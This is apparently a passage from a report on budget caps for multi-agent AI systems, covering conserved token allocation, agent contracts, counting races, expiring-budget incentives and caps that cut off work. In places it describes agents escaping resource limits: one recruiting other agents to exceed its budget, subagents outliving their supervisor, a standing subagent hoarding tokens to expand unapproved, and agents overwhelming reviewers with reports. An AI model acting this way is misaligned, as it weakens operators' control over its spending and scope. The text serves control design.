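| Second child | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| First grandchild | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Second grandchild | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Whole family | 2,100,000 | 1,000,000 |

With separate caps, a parent and its subagents can together spend more than twice the parent's budget while each stays within its own limit. If the first child starts ten more agents with the same cap, the possible total rises to 3.6 million tokens. If each agent's budget must instead come out of its parent's, the first child has 100,000 tokens left, too few to give even one of the ten that cap.

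If a grandchild finishes with 60,000 tokens unused, those tokens can go back to the first child, which then has 160,000. The family's total does not change. *L3M* (2026) describes such a system, which treats a child's budget as a loan, refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left, and returns the loan when the child retires. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for structured exchanges between agents, splits the budget whenever one agent hands work to another. An early version let a parent enlarge its own budget by giving a child a negative amount, but the developers have since fixed this.

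### What an agent contract contains

Ye and Tan build the same rule into a broader agreement with seven parts:

- the input that the agent receives;
- the output it must deliver, with a minimum quality;
- the tools and other skills it may use;
- the resources it may consume, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5;
- the start time and duration;
- the criteria for success;
- the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded.

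An active contract ends when the agent meets the success criteria, breaches a limit or runs out of time, or when somebody cancels it. Because every contract has a duration, an agent with a standing role would need a new one from time to time.

An agent with a contract can write contracts for the agents it starts. If it gives k of them budgets R₁ to Rₖ, then for each resource

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R,

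where R is its own budget. Taken literally, this would let the parent in the example give each child 500,000 tokens and keep nothing for reading their results. Ye and Tan therefore suggest holding back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 per cent, for coordination and unexpected costs.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) instead adds the parent's own spending to the left-hand side. If every parent follows this stricter rule, each branch of the family stays within its share, so the whole family, retries included, stays within the first agent's budget. Its software checks the plan before the first call to a model, while Agent Contracts checks during the work. Checking in advance is safer but requires knowing which agents will start which others.

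### Four experiments with contracts

Token use fell most, by 90 per cent, in pairs of agents in which one wrote code and the other tested it and asked for revisions. Two pairs attempted each of 70 programming problems, one with a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and one with no contract, six rounds and no token limit. Pairs with contracts used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for pairs without. The pairs with contracts solved 37 problems and the others 42, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

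The token cap cannot have produced this saving. Given the average and variance that Ye and Tan report, no pair with a contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, well short of the cap. Agents with contracts also had half as many rounds, a limit on calls to the model and information about how much they had used. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. Usage without contracts varied enormously, so a few runaway pairs probably account for much of the difference.

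In the second experiment, three agents worked in sequence on each of 50 research topics and shared 100,000 tokens. Their allocations never exceeded the total, but this mostly tests the software's arithmetic, since a program that refuses excessive allocations should never record one. A more informative result is that one agent with a cap of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The system counts a call's tokens only when the call ends, so it can't stop a call that is already running over the cap. A reserve of 15 per cent of the shared total would not quite have covered the 16,000-token overrun.

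The other two experiments concerned the quality of the work. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with an eight-second limit and no extended reasoning solved 70 per cent, while one with 30 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86 per cent. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23 per cent fewer tokens, with no significant loss of quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted anything.

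All four experiments used small, fast Gemini models on short tasks. The results support limits on loops, but they cannot show whether a contract would restrain a subagent that has held a role for months.

### Keeping an accurate count

A fixed total limits spending only if each agent's claim is recorded before another agent checks the balance. Suppose two subagents share 100,000 tokens, and each checks that this is enough for a job that needs 80,000. If both start before either records its claim, they spend 160,000. Khan reproduced this fault, and agents sharing a budget overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent when a lock made the second agent wait until the first had recorded its claim.

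For this to work, an agent has to reserve the most a call could cost before making it. Khan's default estimate was four to six times the actual cost, so an agent near its cap might have to stop even though it could afford several more calls.

Failed messages cause a subtler problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a parent that may make two payments and assigns one to each of two agents. The second agent pays. The first sends its payment but gets no reply, so the system assumes the payment failed and refunds the parent. The second agent uses the refund to pay again, and then the first agent's payment goes through. The agents have now made three payments on a budget of two, although every allocation looked correct at the time.

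Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep the first payment's budget reserved until the payment service confirms what happened. If it never does, that part of the budget stays locked permanently. This seems reasonable for payments, which are hard to reverse, but may be excessive for a few thousand tokens.

### Limits on more than tokens

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues that limits should be a basic principle of AI design. It proposes building systems from agents with deliberately narrow abilities, information, permissions and budgets, and relying on the combination to do what no single agent can. For example, no single agent in a company should combine the abilities to read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company. Some limits would be hard, like a fixed budget, and others soft, like a penalty for using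 more computing power.

They expect such systems to be less generally capable for the same computing power, but think this is worth accepting because operators could isolate failures and restrict harmful abilities. They also want limits on orchestrators, since one with access to everything would recreate the problem at a higher level. They suggest giving each orchestrator a narrow mandate or having several check one another.

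This is a position paper, and its proposal carries a risk to be expected on the bureaucratic view. Agents with narrow roles are less dangerous individually, but in Shen and colleagues' experiments they did their part of a harmful project without considering the whole. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that groups of limited agents bring familiar governance problems, including collusion. Somebody would still have to be responsible for the overall result.

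The Australian government's report puts caps in a more modest place. Reid and colleagues discuss subagents that keep running after their supervisor stops, and list three controls:

- A supervisor that shuts down should tell its subagents to shut down too.
- Each agent should have a time limit, in case that message does not arrive.
- The platform should cap the number of subagents, their rate of calls and their use of resources.

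They class the first as prevention and the other two as recovery. The example shows why a cap should not be the only control. If somebody stops the parent just after it has started its two children, that branch can still spend 800,000 tokens. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving each subagent narrower permissions than its supervisor has, and interrupting agents when their permissions change mid-task. An operator who cuts a budget would also want the change to take effect immediately.

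### Whether agents would rush to spend

A cap that renews every month could encourage the spending it is meant to limit. US government agencies lose most of the money they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that the agencies' contract spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the average for other weeks.

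Quality fell as well. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), about 26 per cent of information technology projects begun in the last week of the fiscal year received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3 per cent of those begun earlier. A few very large projects probably explain part of that gap. When Liebman and Mahoney (2013) counted every project equally in their working paper, the difference was smaller. In that comparison, 10.6 per cent of last-week projects scored below the middle category, compared with 5.7 per cent of the rest.

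In their explanation, an agency holds money back because it cannot be sure what it will need later. If no emergency comes, it has money left in September that it is about to lose. Spending a dollar on something worth 30 cents is then better for the agency than returning the dollar, though worse for the public. This explanation does not require officials to want a large budget for its own sake.

A subagent would rush to spend its remaining budget before a deadline only if it knew the budget and the deadline, preferred extra work to unspent tokens, and had permission to find more work. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that mentioning a budget does not alone cause such a rush. They had a small open model repair short programs. When they stated a budget of about 1,500 tokens or less but did not enforce it, average use fell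 slightly, from 10,088 tokens to 9,281. But each run ended when the agent solved its task, so it could not look for other ways to spend what was left.

Training may affect agents' spending more than deadlines do. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents trained to keep within a budget generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger. They also used more on harder tasks, which is sensible. But such an agent might still use more of a generous budget than the task requires, at any time of the month.

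The people who own subagents may be more likely than the subagents themselves to rush to spend a budget before it expires. A team that will lose its unused AI credits in December has the same reason to spend them as a federal agency with expiring funds, and letting its agents take on extra work is an easy way to do it.

An operator could give two groups of subagents the same standing job and monthly budget, but let only one group keep unspent tokens. If the group whose tokens expire spent more in the last few days of the month without finding more faults, the expiring budget would be the likely cause.

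### Carry-over and returned budgets

Letting agencies keep unspent money seems to reduce the rush to spend at the end of the year. The Department of Justice, which can carry over some of its funds for information technology, did only 3.4 per cent of its IT spending in the last week of the year, compared with 12.1 per cent at other agencies. The evidence that carry-over also improved quality is much weaker, because it comes from a single project that the department began in the last week of a year.

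In Liebman and Mahoney's model, an agency saves nothing if Congress cuts its next budget by the amount it carried over. Letting the agency keep half its savings does not fully solve the problem, because it still loses the other half if it doesn't spend it. But allowing carry-over for just four months brings 90 per cent of the benefit of unlimited carry-over.

Ye and Tan's contracts return unused tokens to a shared pool, and L3M returns them to the parent. A government agency would find returning unspent money no better than letting it expire, since it would lose the money either way. Returning tokens should cause less trouble for a subagent with a finite task, which has no use for them once it has finished.

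A subagent with a standing role is a harder case, because it could build up a reserve if unused tokens carried over. Suppose the test watcher receives 200,000 tokens a week and uses 150,000. After 26 weeks it has saved 1.3 million tokens, and could spend 1.5 million the next week on helpers and dashboards without approval. Limiting the reserve to one week's allowance would cover an unusually busy week but not an expansion of that size.

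The watcher's owner should also base each new budget on the workload, not on what the watcher spent last time. Otherwise a frugal subagent's budget shrinks while a wasteful one's stays the same or grows, regardless of their goals.

### Pooling and costs outside the meter

A conserved total limits only agents whose budgets come from the same source. In the July 2026 incident, the agents had separate budgets, but one got others to do much of its work, which gave it far more effort than its own budget allowed. If agents from different companies cooperated like this, no parent's budget would limit the group. The operators would have to restrict communication between the agents or agree on a joint cap.

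Pooling can also hide one agent's growth within a family. Ye and Tan point out that when unused tokens go into a shared pool, agents that need more use what efficient agents save. If the second child in the example always uses its 400,000 tokens and then draws on the others' savings, the family stays within its limit while that child takes a growing share. The operator would notice only by tracking each agent's withdrawals.

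Tokens can also be double counted. If two agents each pass a claim on the same 100,000 tokens to a shared reviewer, the reviewer would appear to have 200,000. Zhu and Wang prevent this by giving every part of the budget exactly one owner at a time.

Limits on tokens can also miss some costs. Khan warns that providers bill for some models' hidden reasoning, which an ordinary limit on answer length does not restrict. A token cap would also have done little to reduce the DN42 agent's bill, which was mostly for servers. Contracts that limit several resources at once handle such costs better, but only if the software has the prices. Concordat's software counts tokens itself and leaves dollar costs to the application that uses it.

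Human supervisors' attention may be the scarcest resource. A subagent could stay within its token cap while filing so many reports that nobody reads them properly. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. An operator could also limit how many times each subagent can request human attention.

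### Work cut off halfway

A cap saves money partly by stopping work that would have succeeded. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, enforcing a token budget cut the share of programs the agent repaired from 73.5 to 53.5 per cent, and cut the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. Without the budget, about a quarter of runs continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these runs used most of the tokens. Most of the savings therefore came from stopping runs that were making no progress, but the cap was tight enough to stop many that would have succeeded. On a second set of programs, raising the cap from roughly one attempt's worth of tokens to four attempts' worth increased the share repaired from 63 to 82 per cent.

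Longer tasks have the same problem. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable products. A cap of 5 million tokens ended 21 of the 60 runs before the agent declared its work complete. Some of these agents did substantially better when the researchers let them continue, although many of the weak results were unrelated to the budget.

Telling agents about the cap may help, but the evidence is mixed. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, it worked no better than adding an unrelated sentence to the prompt. But in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that could see their remaining budget changed strategy as it ran down, while one that could not see it searched indiscriminately, used it up and failed. Those agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro on long web searches, which take more planning than repairing a short program.

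It would help more if agents could recognise early that they will not finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models are poor at this, but that training can improve it. The models were consistently too optimistic, and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed when they should have alerted the user.

Unfinished work also gives a subagent a strong case for more tokens. Suppose one has spent its 400,000 tokens on moving a database and needs another 200,000 to finish, and the completed move is worth 500,000 tokens to the company. The whole job was not worth 600,000, but once the first 400,000 have been spent, it makes sense to spend 200,000 more to get something worth 500,000. A subagent that repeatedly underestimates how many tokens it needs could therefore spend well past its caps, with its owner's approval each time.

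To avoid this, the operator can divide the job into stages that each leave something usable, and fund them one at a time. The cap should also leave enough for the agent to save its work and report what remains. According to Nabi and colleagues, the coding agent SWE-agent already submits whatever edits it has made when it exceeds its budget. But their own test discarded any answer that arrived after the budget had run out, even a correct one.
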